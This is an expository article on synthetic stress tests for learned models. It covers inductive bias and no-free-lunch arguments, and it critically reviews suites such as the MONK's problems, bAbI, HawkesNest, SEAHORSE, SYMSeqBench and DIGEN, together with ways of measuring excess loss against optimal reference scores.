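# Synthetic stress tests for learned models: how controlled data reveals inductive bias and failure

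## What a synthetic stress test is and what it can show

A synthetic stress test is an experiment in which researchers write the rule behind a dataset, make the data harder in a controlled way, and record where a machine-learning model starts to give wrong answers. The method is older than deep learning. Researchers have applied it to decision trees, statistical regression methods, neural networks and, more recently, large language models. Its main advantage is that the researcher knows the right answer to every example, including those not yet generated.

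The data-generating process is the rule, usually partly random, that produces a dataset. Nobody can write down the rule behind a hospital's patient records, for example. A synthetic dataset comes from a rule that someone has written down, and the program that runs this rule and outputs examples is called the generator. A stress-test suite is a set of synthetic datasets designed to locate failures rather than to rank models on a single score.

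Suppose a generator produces only three training points, with inputs 0, 10 and 20 and outputs equal to the inputs. The straight line y = x passes through all three. So does a step function with levels at 0, 10 and 20 that jumps halfway between the points. Linear regression can return only straight lines, so it returns the line. A regression tree divides the range of inputs into intervals and gives one constant output for each, so it returns the steps. At input 12, the line gives 12 and the tree gives 10. At input 40, the line gives 40 and the tree still gives 20, because its last interval has no upper end. These predictions differ because the two methods have different inductive biases. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one generalisation rather than another when both fit the training data. Here the bias lies in the kind of function each method can return. In a neural network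 it may lie in the architecture, the learning rule or the settings of the training run.

Researchers usually check a model by its held-out score, which measures its performance on unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data. If inputs only ever take the values 0, 10 and 20, both learners get a perfect held-out score no matter how many examples the researcher draws. This is a small example of underspecification. The learners' predictions differ only under distribution shift, when the data in use differs from the training data, as with an input of 40. Which learner is wrong then depends on the generator. If its rule is y = x, the tree is wrong by 10 at input 30 and by 20 at input 40. Distance from the training range is a complexity axis here, meaning an aspect of the generator that the researcher can increase while keeping the others fixed.

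Real suites have more complex axes. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), a study of language models on tables with few labels, uses small random neural networks as generators. Each network receives random inputs and labels them by the sign of its output. The study creates seven levels of difficulty by varying the number of layers, the hidden size and the number of inputs, any of which could serve as an axis. A suite that increased all three together could show that a model fails, but not which change caused the failure.

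### Why every learner needs a bias

The standard definition of bias in machine learning comes from a 1980 report by Tom Mitchell, who defined it as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins). Mitchell argued that consistency alone cannot determine the output for a case outside the training data, since an unseen case could have any output.

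Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner observes the outputs for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions, or a fraction 1/k, give each possible output. A learner that treats all the fitting functions alike can therefore only guess at unseen inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, in which the inputs 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. About 288 quintillion functions fit. One is f(x) = x, which gives 0 at input 0. Another is the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19, which gives 9 at input 0.

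Most people prefer the line, but they can't justify that just by saying it comes from a smaller family. Although this world has 361 linear functions and 130,321 cubics of any kind, the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the functions that begin x³ − 4x² and differ only in their last two coefficients. That family looks contrived, but the data don't rule it out.

Wolpert (1996) proved the general result, one of the no-free-lunch theorems, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower error outside the training set on as many target rules as the other. This holds even for cross-validation, the common practice of hiding part of the training data and picking the algorithm that predicts the hidden part best. Picking the algorithm that predicts it worst would give lower error on just as many target rules. When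 the answers are yes or no, every learner's accuracy on unseen cases is 50% on average across all target rules.

These averages run over all possible rules, and almost all possible rules are patternless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are far from patternless. They used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary image and table datasets to far below the size that random labels would need. So the theorem doesn't rule out learning in practice, but it does mean that no learner can be called best until somebody specifies what the data are like. Researchers can still ask which bias suits which data, and they can test this directly when they control the generator.

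Goldblum and colleagues think a general preference for simple rules suits a great deal of real data. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the length of a description depends on the language used, and that any preference can be recast as a preference for short descriptions in some language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise treats the simplicity bias as a substantive assumption about which models are good, one that needs its own argument. Past success cannot supply the first bias either, because learning from past problems which bias to adopt is itself a learning problem, subject to the same counting argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) offer a partial answer. They argue that many standard algorithms do not carry one fixed bias, because the user supplies a model for each application, and that the algorithm can be justified relative to that model.

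That last view fits stress testing well, but whoever writes the generator also decides which learners will do well on its data. If the rule in the three-point example had been a staircase, the tree would have beaten the line. A win on a suite is therefore informative only if we also know the rule that generated the data.

It is even possible to put a number on how much bias a task demands. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, start from a very broad set of candidate functions, keep those that fit the training data, and ask what fraction of them also does well on the test distribution. The negative logarithm of that fraction is the information that the learner's bias has to provide:

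I = −log P(low test error | low training error)

On their estimates, recognising handwritten digits requires less of it than classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

### Why real data seldom give the cause of a failure

When a model fails on a real dataset, the researcher usually cannot tell which of several explanations is right, because the generating rule is unknown and each example mixes several mechanisms. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, made this criticism of the reading tests of their day, such as a set of 660 stories with questions. To answer one question, a system might have to work out whom a pronoun refers to, draw a deduction and apply some common sense. A wrong answer does not show which step failed, and the researcher cannot regenerate the same data without the pronouns to test that step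 separately.

A generator makes it easy to rerun a test. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) applies the statistical theory of experimental design to image models. It measures how sensitive the model is to each factor in the generator, then compares those sensitivities with what the task requires. The researcher uses the comparison to decide which images to generate next.

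Synthetic stress tests are less realistic than tests on real data. *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) notes that real datasets rarely offer repeated experiments with known ground truth, while hand-made simulations often miss the complexity of real data. It also shows that a generator can give very misleading results. For one standard estimator of a treatment's effect, the error on the real-data benchmark was −0.0012. A simulator that used a language model gave −0.0029, which is close enough to be useful. An older type of simulator, a generative adversarial network, gave −0.1025, and for a second estimator it gave an error with the wrong sign.

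### Robots, regression functions and short stories

The MONK's problems are among the earliest suites that clearly show the link between bias and failure. They came out of a 1991 summer school in Belgium, where the participants had heard about so many learning algorithms that they wanted a common test. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) describes imaginary robots by six attributes: head shape, body shape, whether the robot smiles, what it holds, jacket colour and whether it wears a tie. There are 432 possible robots, and each problem uses a rule to define a class of them.

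A robot satisfies the first rule if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. It satisfies the second if exactly two of its six attributes take the first value on their lists. It satisfies the third if it has a green jacket and a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. For the third rule, the organisers deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training examples. The training sets contained between 122 and 169 robots. The table shows the percentage of all 432 robots that each of the selected methods classified correctly. Its first row, calculated from the rules, is the score for always giving the more common answer.

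| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 50.0 | 67.1 | 52.8 |
| ID3 (decision tree) | 98.6 | 67.9 | 94.4 |
| mFOIL (rule learner) | 100 | 69.2 | 100 |
| AQ17-DCI (rule learner that builds new attributes) | 100 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Backpropagation (neural network) | 100 | 100 | 93.1 |

In the second column, ID3 and mFOIL barely beat a constant answer, though they are nearly perfect elsewhere. A decision tree tests one attribute at a time, and "exactly two of six" has no short description using such tests. The researcher who ran mFOIL blamed its bias towards shorter rules and the small number of examples for each part of the rule. AQ17-DCI succeeded because it could construct a new attribute that counts how many of the original attributes take their first value, which reduces the whole rule to a single condition.

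The scores also overstate how well the methods generalised, because the test set was all 432 robots, including the training examples. If ID3 classified all 169 training robots correctly on the second problem, it got only about 124 of the other 263 right, or 47%. The first problem had 124 training robots, which left 308 unseen. If every possible labelling is equally likely at the start, a learner needs 308 bits of bias to get all of those right, by the measure of Boopathy and colleagues, and several methods had a suitable bias built in.

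According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MONK's Problems* (1992), the MONK's problems were the basis of a first international comparison of learning algorithms, in which each researcher advocated the technique they tested. The organisers saw this as a protection against bias, since every method had a skilled user. But it also let advocates choose which programs to report. The AQ17-DCI group had several related programs and reported only those it thought well suited to each problem.

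In the same year, statistics got a suite of its own. Friedman (1991), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, introduced a method that builds a curve or surface out of joined pieces and determines from the data how many pieces to use. To test it he wrote functions whose structure he knew. The best known takes ten inputs, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and Rasmussen (1996), in *add10 dataset*, gives it as

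y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Inputs six to ten do nothing. The function thus poses separate problems at once: an interaction between two inputs, a curve, two straight-line effects and five distractions. Friedman fitted 100 fresh datasets at each of three sample sizes. With 50 examples, a version of the method that could not represent interactions at all was more accurate than the versions that could, although the rule contains a strong one. With 200 examples the order was reversed. The suitability of a bias depends on the amount of data as well as on the rule, and Friedman could see this only because he knew that the interaction was there. He also ran the method on pure noise, to check that it would not report structure where none existed.

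Weston and colleagues applied the approach to language with the bAbI tasks. A small simulator, much like a text adventure game, moves characters and objects between rooms and prints what happens in simple English, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Each of the 20 tasks is meant to test one skill. The first requires one fact ("Mary travelled to the office. Where is Mary?"), the second requires two, and the third requires three. Each method was given 1,000 training questions per task and needed 95% accuracy to pass.

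The results pointed to specific faults in the model. The authors' own Memory Network, a neural network that looks up earlier sentences in a stored list, scored 100% on questions that needed one or two supporting facts and 20% on those that needed three. It made exactly two look-ups, and its score on three facts rose to 100% once the authors let it make a variable number. It failed on questions that differed only in word order, such as "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?", until they gave it short word sequences instead of unordered words. Its score on yes-or-no questions stayed near 50% until they added a nonlinear matching function.

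Some of the remaining failures had more to do with the amount of data than with the model. Listing objects took 5,000 examples and counting them took 10,000, but the model still failed at path finding and positional reasoning with 10,000. Weston and colleagues concluded that a learner that fails a task will probably fail on real problems that need the same reasoning, but one that passes may still be far from general reasoning. They called the tasks a complement to real data. Researchers still use them, and *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) describes their difficulty as growing with the number of statements before each question, so that number can serve as a complexity axis.

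### Testing a learner and testing a finished model

The bAbI tasks come in English, in Hindi, and in English with the words shuffled so that no person can read it. A method that learns only from the training examples should do about equally well on all three, while one that also uses outside knowledge of English should do worse on the Hindi and shuffled versions. According to the bAbI paper, the tasks are meant to test learning, so a hand-coded solution or a large existing question-answering system would miss their purpose even if it scored well.

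Researchers use synthetic data in two kinds of experiment. In the first, they train a model from scratch on synthetic data. The generator produced everything the model has seen, so its errors are evidence about the learner, meaning the architecture, the training procedure and the amount of data. In the second, they give synthetic problems to a model whose training is over, such as a commercial language model. This tests what the model has already learned from text that the researchers mostly have not seen. That text may include the test itself; the bAbI tasks, for example, have been public since 2015. If a finished model correctly answers a bAbI question such as "Where is Mary?", that does not show that its architecture learns such rules quickly from examples, and a wrong answer does not show that the architecture could not learn them.

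Goldblum and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment to examine which number sequences language models favour. They wrote small languages for generating the sequences, so that they could measure how complex each one was. GPT-3, a finished model from 2020, reliably favoured simpler sequences, and its larger and better versions did so more strongly. Untrained GPT models with random weights also favoured simple sequences. Some of the bias was therefore present before training, and a test of GPT-3 alone could not have separated that part from what the model learned from its training text.

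## Building the generator and its difficulty settings

To build a stress-test suite, researchers write a generator, decide what will count as harder data, and find a way to make the data harder in that respect alone. *HawkesNest* (Aalaila, Mukherjee and colleagues, June 2026) illustrates all three steps. Its generator simulates events that have a time and a place and can trigger further events, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. The suite tests models of such events. Researchers fit these models to records of crimes, epidemics and traffic accidents.

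The basic principle is to change one aspect of the generator and keep the rest fixed. If a setting made the pattern of events more intricate but also produced more events, a model would have more data to learn from, so its score could improve even as the pattern became harder. HawkesNest is therefore meant to change the pattern while keeping fixed the overall event rate, the stability of the process, and the simulation budget, which limits how much data the simulator produces.

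### How the simulated events arise

The generator is a Hawkes process, a standard model in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while. Its intensity λ is the expected rate of events at place s and time t, given everything that has happened so far:

λ(s, t) = μ(s, t) + Σⱼ φ(s − sⱼ, t − tⱼ)

The sum runs over all earlier events. The background rate μ covers events that need no trigger. The triggering kernel φ gives the extra rate that each earlier event contributes, depending on how far away and how long ago it happened. If a neighbourhood has a background rate of 2 emergency calls a day, and two recent calls currently add 0.5 and 0.3, the intensity is 2.8 calls a day.

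Adding up the kernel over all distances and delays gives η, the average number of events that one event directly triggers. With η = 0.5, each background event triggers 0.5 events on average, those trigger 0.25, and so on, so the family, including the background event, has an average of 1/(1 − η) = 2 members. With η = 0.9, the average is 10. At 1 or above, the process can grow without limit, so the simulator keeps η below 1. Raising η from 0.5 to 0.9 would multiply the number of events by five.

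To produce a dataset, the simulator generates random candidate events at a high constant rate and keeps each with a probability proportional to the intensity at its time and place. The simulator can also calculate the true intensity everywhere, so researchers can compare a model's estimate with the true value.

### The four axes

HawkesNest has four complexity axes, each tied to one part of the generator. Each axis has a setting θ, which starts at 0 and changes that part, and a formula that gives a complexity index α. Aalaila and colleagues calculate the indices from the generator instead of estimating them from simulated events, because an estimate would mix the structure of the process with sampling noise.

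Space-time entanglement changes the triggering kernel. Most models of such events assume a separable kernel g(τ)h(r), in which one function of the delay τ multiplies one function of the displacement r. Late aftershocks then scatter exactly as widely as early ones. With an entangled kernel, aftershocks might start close to the first shock and spread outwards over time. HawkesNest multiplies the separable kernel by a further factor:

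φ_θ(r, τ) = c_θ g(τ) h(r) exp(θ z(r, τ))

Here z is a fixed pattern, positive for some combinations of displacement and delay and negative for others. At θ = 0 the extra factor equals 1 and the kernel is separable. As θ rises, the kernel gains weight where z is high and loses it where z is low. The constant c_θ rescales the kernel to keep η the same.

Suppose that 60% of emergency calls come from a commercial zone and 70% come during the day. A separable model treats place and time as independent, so it would predict that 42% of all calls are daytime calls from the commercial zone. The true figure could be 55% with the same two overall shares.

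For the index, Aalaila and colleagues pair each setting with two Gaussian variables that have correlation ρ. They take the mutual information of the two variables, −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is zero when the variables are independent and rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1. They then divide by its value at the highest setting in use. If the correlation is 0.5 at the current setting and 0.9 at the highest, the index is

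α_ent = 0.144 / 0.830 ≈ 0.17

These Gaussian variables stand in for the kernel that produces the events, which does not enter the formula for the index. The index depends instead on the correlation that the designers assign to each setting. The experiments also use kernels other than the one above, with travelling waves in one group of datasets and a factor of 1 + rτ in another. Two datasets with the same index can therefore differ in how strongly space and time depend on each other.

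Background heterogeneity changes μ. The generator mixes a uniform background with a fixed map g whose average is 1:

μ_θ(s, t) = λ₀[(1 − θ) + θg(s, t)]

The average background rate is λ₀ at every setting. The index is the variance of μ_θ/λ₀, which equals θ² times the variance of g. Suppose a city has two zones of equal area, where g is 1.6 and 0.4. Each value differs from the average by 0.6, so the variance of g is 0.36. At θ = 0.5 the zones have 1.3 and 0.7 times the mean rate, and

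α_het = 0.5² × 0.36 = 0.09

Aalaila and colleagues describe their indices as running from 0 to 1, but a variance has no upper limit. If the map put all the background events in a tenth of the area, g would be 10 there and 0 elsewhere, and the index would reach 9 at θ = 1. So an index of 0.5 on one axis does not represent the same difficulty as 0.5 on another.

Cross-type interaction applies when events come in several types, such as medical calls, disturbances and noise complaints. A branching matrix A lists how many events of each type one event of any type triggers on average. HawkesNest sets it to

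A_θ = δI + θB

where δ is the amount by which each type triggers itself, and B is a fixed pattern of triggering between types, stronger within groups of types than between groups. At θ = 0 the types have no effect on each other. The index is

α_int = (‖A‖ / η_max) √(Q / Q_max)

The first factor is the size of the matrix A (its spectral norm) relative to the largest size the simulator allows. The second depends on Q, which measures how strongly triggering is concentrated within groups. The paper treats the second factor as constant once θ is above zero, so above that point the index rises only with the size of A. The simulator shrinks the whole matrix when needed to keep the process stable.

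Domain topology changes the space in which events occur. Traffic accidents follow roads and sewer overflows follow river basins, so two points that are close on a map may be far apart along the network. The generator scatters points over a square, joins every pair that is closer than a certain radius, and keeps the largest connected piece. A higher θ means a smaller radius, fewer links and longer routes. The index compares the average straight-line distance between points with the average distance along the network:

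α_top = 1 − (average straight-line distance / average network distance)

Averages of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, give an index of 0.375.

### Why the rest never stays entirely fixed

Every setting changes more than one property of the data. The heterogeneity axis keeps the average rate fixed but changes the local counts. In the city with two zones, 1,000 background events split evenly at θ = 0 and 800 to 200 at θ = 1, so a model that does badly in the quiet zone may have too few examples from it. On the entanglement axis, the single number c_θ fixes the total amount of triggering but not, in general, how the triggered events spread over time. Aalaila and colleagues describe the temporal decay as fixed too, which requires a suitable choice of z.

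The conflict is greatest on the interaction axis. Suppose there are two types, each event triggers an average of 0.3 events of its own type, and a higher θ adds an average of 0.2 events of the other type. The average family, which includes a background event and all its descendants, grows from 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 events to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. To keep the overall event rate the same, the background rate has to fall by 29%, and the share of triggered events rises from 30% to 50%. The researcher can fix the overall rate or the background rate, but not both. A higher index also brings the process closer to instability, because the size of A is part of the index.

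"Fix the rest" therefore always means fixing a particular list of quantities. Interpreting a sweep requires knowing that list, because a quantity missing from it may explain the result.

### Checking the indices

Aalaila and colleagues checked whether each index responds only to its own setting. They chose five values for each of the four settings and ran each of the 625 combinations five times. The 3,125 runs took about 62 hours on one processor core. They divided the variation in each index into a part due to its own setting and a part due to interactions between settings. Each index's own setting explained 99.0% of the variation for the heterogeneity index and, after rounding, 100% for each of the other three.

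This result follows almost directly from the formulas. The formula for heterogeneity contains only the heterogeneity setting, and the same holds for the other indices. The check was worth doing because it can expose a programming error. But it didn't involve a model, so it cannot show that the four difficulties are independent for a model.

The settings may well not affect a model's errors independently, even if their indices are perfectly independent. For example, a model might mistake a busy zone that moves across a city for a chain of triggered events, and might do so more often when the triggered events also drift. Heterogeneity and entanglement would then cause more errors together than the sum of their separate effects. To find out, researchers would have to train a model at each combination of settings and divide up the variation in its score in the same way. The model tests in HawkesNest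 are narrower. One set raises entanglement alone, another raises entanglement and heterogeneity together, and none varies interaction or topology.

The paper also limits the indices to comparing datasets within one family of mechanisms. Replacing a map of fixed zones with a map of moving hot spots creates a different test, so index values from the two should not be compared.

### AutoSTPP under rising entanglement

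The test that varies only entanglement has four levels, from L0, where the kernel is separable, to L3. At each level, Aalaila and colleagues trained AutoSTPP, a neural network that models the intensity jointly over space and time. They measured its loss on unseen events (lower is better) and the correlation between its estimated intensity and the true one.

| AutoSTPP in HawkesNest | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
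|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | −1.832 | −1.824 | −1.826 | −1.779 |
| Correlation with true intensity | 0.732 | 0.687 | 0.672 | 0.580 |

The loss barely changes until L3, while the correlation falls with each level. Aalaila and colleagues concluded that the loss can partly hide a failure to recover the underlying structure. They also found that the loss stayed higher on L3 than on the other levels however long they trained the model, and suggested that the model's inductive bias or optimisation was limited.

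The best possible loss also changes from level to level, which weakens the comparison of losses. A perfect model could have a higher loss at L3 than at L0, and more training would not close that gap either. *SEAHORSE* (Aalaila, Vollmer and Großmann, 2026) returns to the same four levels, trains and scores many models with a common procedure, and reports how far each model's loss exceeds that of the true process. The table gives this excess in nats per event for a selection of models. An excess of 0.25 nats means that the true process gives the observed events a probability density about 28% higher than the model does, as a geometric average.

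| Excess loss in SEAHORSE | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best separable Hawkes model | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AutoSTPP | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| DeepSTPP | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| NJSDE | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| NSMPP | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.56 |

AutoSTPP now had the lowest excess of any neural model at every level, and its correlation with the true intensity stayed above 0.95. The correlation of DeepSTPP, another neural model, fell from 0.94 to 0.65. AutoSTPP's earlier drop to 0.580 therefore can't be a fixed property of its architecture. The difference must come from the training, the evaluation or the details of the data, and stress test results depend on all of these as well as the architecture. DeepSTPP's drop may also not be due to its architecture alone, because its loss was still improving when its training budget ran out.

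A flat row in the table can reflect a poor fit at every level rather than robustness. NJSDE, another neural model, does about equally well at L0 and L3, but it is almost a nat from the true process at both. It already misses so much of the pattern at L0 that entanglement can't make its fit much worse. Scores for predicting the time of the next event were flat for every model, so a researcher who looked only at those would have found no effect of entanglement.

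*SEAHORSE* also covers 13 real datasets. AutoSTPP had the lowest loss on four of them and a model called Attn-CNF on six, but *SEAHORSE* left Attn-CNF out of the synthetic comparison because it takes so long to train.

### Did the Hawkes models fail because of a mismatch?

The other set of tests in HawkesNest raises heterogeneity and entanglement together in five steps. Aalaila and colleagues ran it on a Hawkes model and a Cox–Hawkes model, which adds a random background that varies over space and time. Both models belong to the same family as the generator, and both models' scores fell steadily. Aalaila and colleagues regard this as their main result. They argue that the models are so close to the generator that the decline "indicates a genuine modeling limitation rather than a family mismatch".

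A model matches a generator if some choice of its parameters reproduces the generator's rule. The usual Hawkes model has a separable kernel, so it can match the generator at the first step, where entanglement is zero. At later steps, the model and the generator both still add triggered effects to a background, but the generator's kernel contains the factor 1 + rτ, which no separable kernel can reproduce.

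The first row of the SEAHORSE table measures this kind of mismatch directly. The best separable Hawkes model loses nothing at L0 and 0.25 nats per event at L3. More data or longer training would not reduce this loss, because the row already gives the best fit such a model can reach. These figures come from the travelling-wave kernels, so they do not show how much of the decline in the five-step test was due to mismatch. They do show that mismatch, which the paper rules out as the cause, can make a Hawkes model decline.

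Since the HawkesNest scores are raw likelihoods, some of the decline may also come from a change in the best possible score. To separate these causes, researchers could fit the parameters of a Hawkes model that uses the generator's entangled kernel, and measure its excess loss. If that model's performance also declined, mismatch could not be the explanation.

### Counting the sequences a grammar allows

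HawkesNest defines complexity through the settings of one simulator. Other suites define it by a count, such as the number of moves needed to solve a puzzle, or by a calculated property of the rule that generates the data. *SYMSeqBench* (Zajzon, Bouhadjar and colleagues, 2026) uses a calculated property for sequences of symbols. It generates the sequences from regular grammars, which are networks of states with permitted transitions between them. Each state outputs a symbol, and every path through the network gives a legal sequence.

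Their main index is topological entropy, the rate at which the number of legal sequences grows with length. Take two symbols, A and B, and allow everything except B followed by B. There are 2 legal sequences of length one, 3 of length two, 5 of length three and 8 of length four, and the ratio between successive counts approaches 1.618. The same number is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which has a 1 for each permitted transition and a 0 for each forbidden one:

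| | next A | next B |
|---|---|---|
| after A | 1 | 1 |
| after B | 1 | 0 |

The topological entropy is the natural logarithm of that eigenvalue, about 0.48. Without the restriction, the count doubles with each symbol, and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69.

The program can also search for a network with a target entropy. It starts with a random network and revises one transition at a time, favouring changes that bring it closer to that entropy and to other requirements, such as a given density of transitions. A researcher can thus generate many different grammars of about the same complexity and check whether a failure depends on one particular grammar.

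Topological entropy rates a grammar as more difficult when it allows more variety, regardless of how often each transition occurs. Suppose that in the grammar above B follows A only once in a thousand times. The output is then almost entirely As and very easy to predict, but the entropy is still 0.48. The index also applies only to regular grammars, so it can't measure the complexity of rules such as matching brackets nested to any depth.

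Variety can even make a task easier. Zajzon and colleagues gave a biologically inspired network sequences in which the first symbol determines the last, with filler symbols in between. Adding a second kind of filler improved the network's performance, even though it enlarged the set of possible sequences. The researchers point to similar findings in humans.

Their comparison of standard architectures also changes more than one aspect at a time. The networks received recordings of spoken commands instead of symbols and had to identify the state behind each recording, even when several states shared a symbol. The table gives the percentage correct.

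| Topological entropy | Transformer | GRU | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71 | 86.6 | 92.9 | 88.8 |
| 2.61 | 45.1 | 46.3 | 60.6 |

The GRU, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one item to the next, performs best at the lower entropy. At the higher entropy, the best performer is Mamba, a newer architecture that also reads in sequence. Zajzon and colleagues infer that Mamba's design works better as sequences become longer and more complex. But they also used larger networks at the higher entropy, with 8 layers of 1,024 units instead of 4 layers of 256, which raised the parameter count from 1.6–4.3 million to 52–62 million. The grammar, the network size or both may explain the change in ranking. Training both sizes at both entropies would have separated the two effects.

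### Counting bits

Another approach measures complexity by description length. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, apply it to models trained on large collections of time series to forecast new ones. They start with a straight line or a single wave and continue it in two ways. The simple continuation keeps the same pattern, and the complex one adds more waves to it. Describing each added wave takes bits for its frequency, amplitude and phase. If a wave can have one of eight frequencies, four amplitudes and four phases, describing it takes 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 bits, so adding two waves makes the description 14 bits longer.

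The researchers then record which continuation the model assigns the higher probability. When the gap is zero bits, the two continuations are identical, and the simple one scores higher half the time by construction. When the gap is very large, the simple one almost always scores higher. Between these extremes, the largest model in the Chronos forecasting family favored the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller ones did. Goldblum and colleagues found the same tendency in larger GPT-3 models on number sequences.

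As the gap widens, Yu and colleagues deliberately reduce the noise, shorten the transition into the added waves and remove any preview of those waves from the earlier data. At the widest gaps they also make the added waves stronger. Without these changes, the simple continuation would win almost every time at nearly all gaps, and the test would no longer distinguish between models. The shape of each curve therefore reflects these adjustments as well as the number of bits. Model sizes can still be compared, because at any given gap all the models are tested on pairs made in the same way.

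It is less clear what the preference means, because the simple continuation also repeats what came before. A model that only expects patterns to persist would therefore look like one that prefers short descriptions. Telling them apart would require test cases in which the shortest description predicts a change.

Counting bits this way also favours signals that waves describe well. A signal that jumps between 0 and 1 every ten steps can be described in a few words but takes many waves to approximate. As Ebtekar and colleagues objected, the length of a description depends on the language used.

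### Searching for functions that separate classifiers

*Generative and reproducible benchmarks for comprehensive evaluation of machine learning classifiers* (Orzechowski and Moore, 2021) defines difficulty by how existing methods perform. Its suite, DIGEN, consists of 40 mathematical functions found by a search program that compared eight classifiers in pairs. In each comparison, the program looked for a function on which one classifier did well, the other did badly, and the scores of the remaining six were widely spread. The search took millions of hours of computing time.

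Each function takes ten inputs drawn from a normal distribution and returns a number. For each dataset, DIGEN computes that number for 1,000 examples, sorts them and labels one half 0 and the other half 1, so always predicting the same label is right exactly half the time. All 40 datasets have the same size, input distribution and balance of labels, and differ only in the function. Orzechowski and Moore also ran the classifiers on 100 fresh datasets from each function, to guard against functions that separated two methods only by chance in one sample.

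No classifier does best on all 40 functions, which is expected because the search selected for functions on which the classifiers disagree. The suite is more useful for diagnosis. If a new method fails on a function where logistic regression succeeds, its developer can read the formula and look for the part that the method handles badly.

The choice of the original eight classifiers also limits which weaknesses the suite can reveal. Five of them are based on decision trees, and none is a neural network. The search favors functions that separate the classifiers, so it does not favor a function that all eight fail to learn, even if its rule is simple. DIGEN also has no setting that makes a function gradually harder. A researcher can draw more examples from any of the 40 functions, but a method's failure on one of them does not show the level of complexity at which it began to fail.

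## Reference scores and the measurement of failure

A model's loss on a synthetic dataset has two parts. One comes from randomness in the generator, which no model can predict, and the other from the model's errors. On real data, researchers usually see only the total. When they know the generator, they can calculate the first part, which is the best possible score, and subtract it to get the excess loss. They can also compare the structure a model recovered with the structure they built into the data, as HawkesNest does when it correlates estimated and true intensities.

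Suppose a generator labels inputs "yes" or "no" by a fixed rule, in equal numbers, and then flips 10% of the labels at random. Log loss charges a model −log₂ q bits for each label, where q is the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. The best predictor knows the rule and gives its answer a probability of 90%. It pays 0.152 bits on nine labels out of ten and 3.322 bits on the tenth, so its average loss is

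−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

The lowest achievable loss is 0.469 bits if the generator flips 10% of the labels and 0.722 bits if it flips 20%. A model with a loss of 0.60 bits on the first dataset and 0.80 bits on the second is closer to the optimum on the second, because its excess loss falls from 0.131 to 0.078 bits. Raw losses from different difficulty levels are therefore not comparable. Accuracy has the same problem, because the highest achievable accuracy drops from 90% to 80%.

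Excess loss can also mislead. A model that has learned nothing and always answers 50% has a loss of 1 bit on both datasets, so its excess loss falls from 0.531 bits on the first to 0.278 bits on the second, although its predictions are the same. It helps to report the share of the possible improvement over that constant answer that a model achieves. For the model above, the share is (1 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.469) = 75% on the first dataset and (1 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.722) = 72% on the second. Its excess loss is lower on the noisier data, but it has captured slightly less of what was predictable.

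### When the generator draws hidden parameters

Many generators first draw hidden parameters and then use them to produce the data. For example, a generator might pick a coin with either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, each equally likely, and flip it repeatedly. A predictor that is told which coin was picked can achieve an average loss of 0.722 bits per flip from the start. A predictor that is told only how the generator works should start by predicting a 50% chance of heads, which gives a loss of 1 bit on the first flip. After one head, the coin is the 80% one with probability 0.8, so the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. No predictor with the same information can have a lower expected loss than one that updates this way, using Bayes' rule. If the generator instead drew the coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, the correct prediction after one head would be 0.67.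 After four heads in a row, the correct predictions would be 0.80 for the first generator and 0.83 for the second.

The Bayesian predictor is the fair reference for a model that has to learn from many such sequences. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) trained one small transformer on each of these two generators and tested both on coins with biases of 20% and 80%. Over 256 predictions, the transformer that had seen only such coins had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other one. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by almost the same amount, 2.290 bits, so the transformers had learned which coins to expect.

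The best possible score is an average over everything the generator can produce, so a model can beat it on selected cases. On fair coins, a model that always answers 50% does better than a Bayesian predictor that allows for any bias. Feder and Urbanke note that the gap to their reference can be negative when a test fixes a parameter that varied in training.

### Regression inside the prompt

In-context regression is a good example of this kind of comparison. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested a transformer on prompts that each used a new random linear function. Each prompt contained example inputs with 20 coordinates and their outputs, followed by one input without its output. With no noise, 20 examples determine the function's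 20 coefficients, so least squares has zero error with 20 or more examples. The transformer's squared error, divided by 20, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

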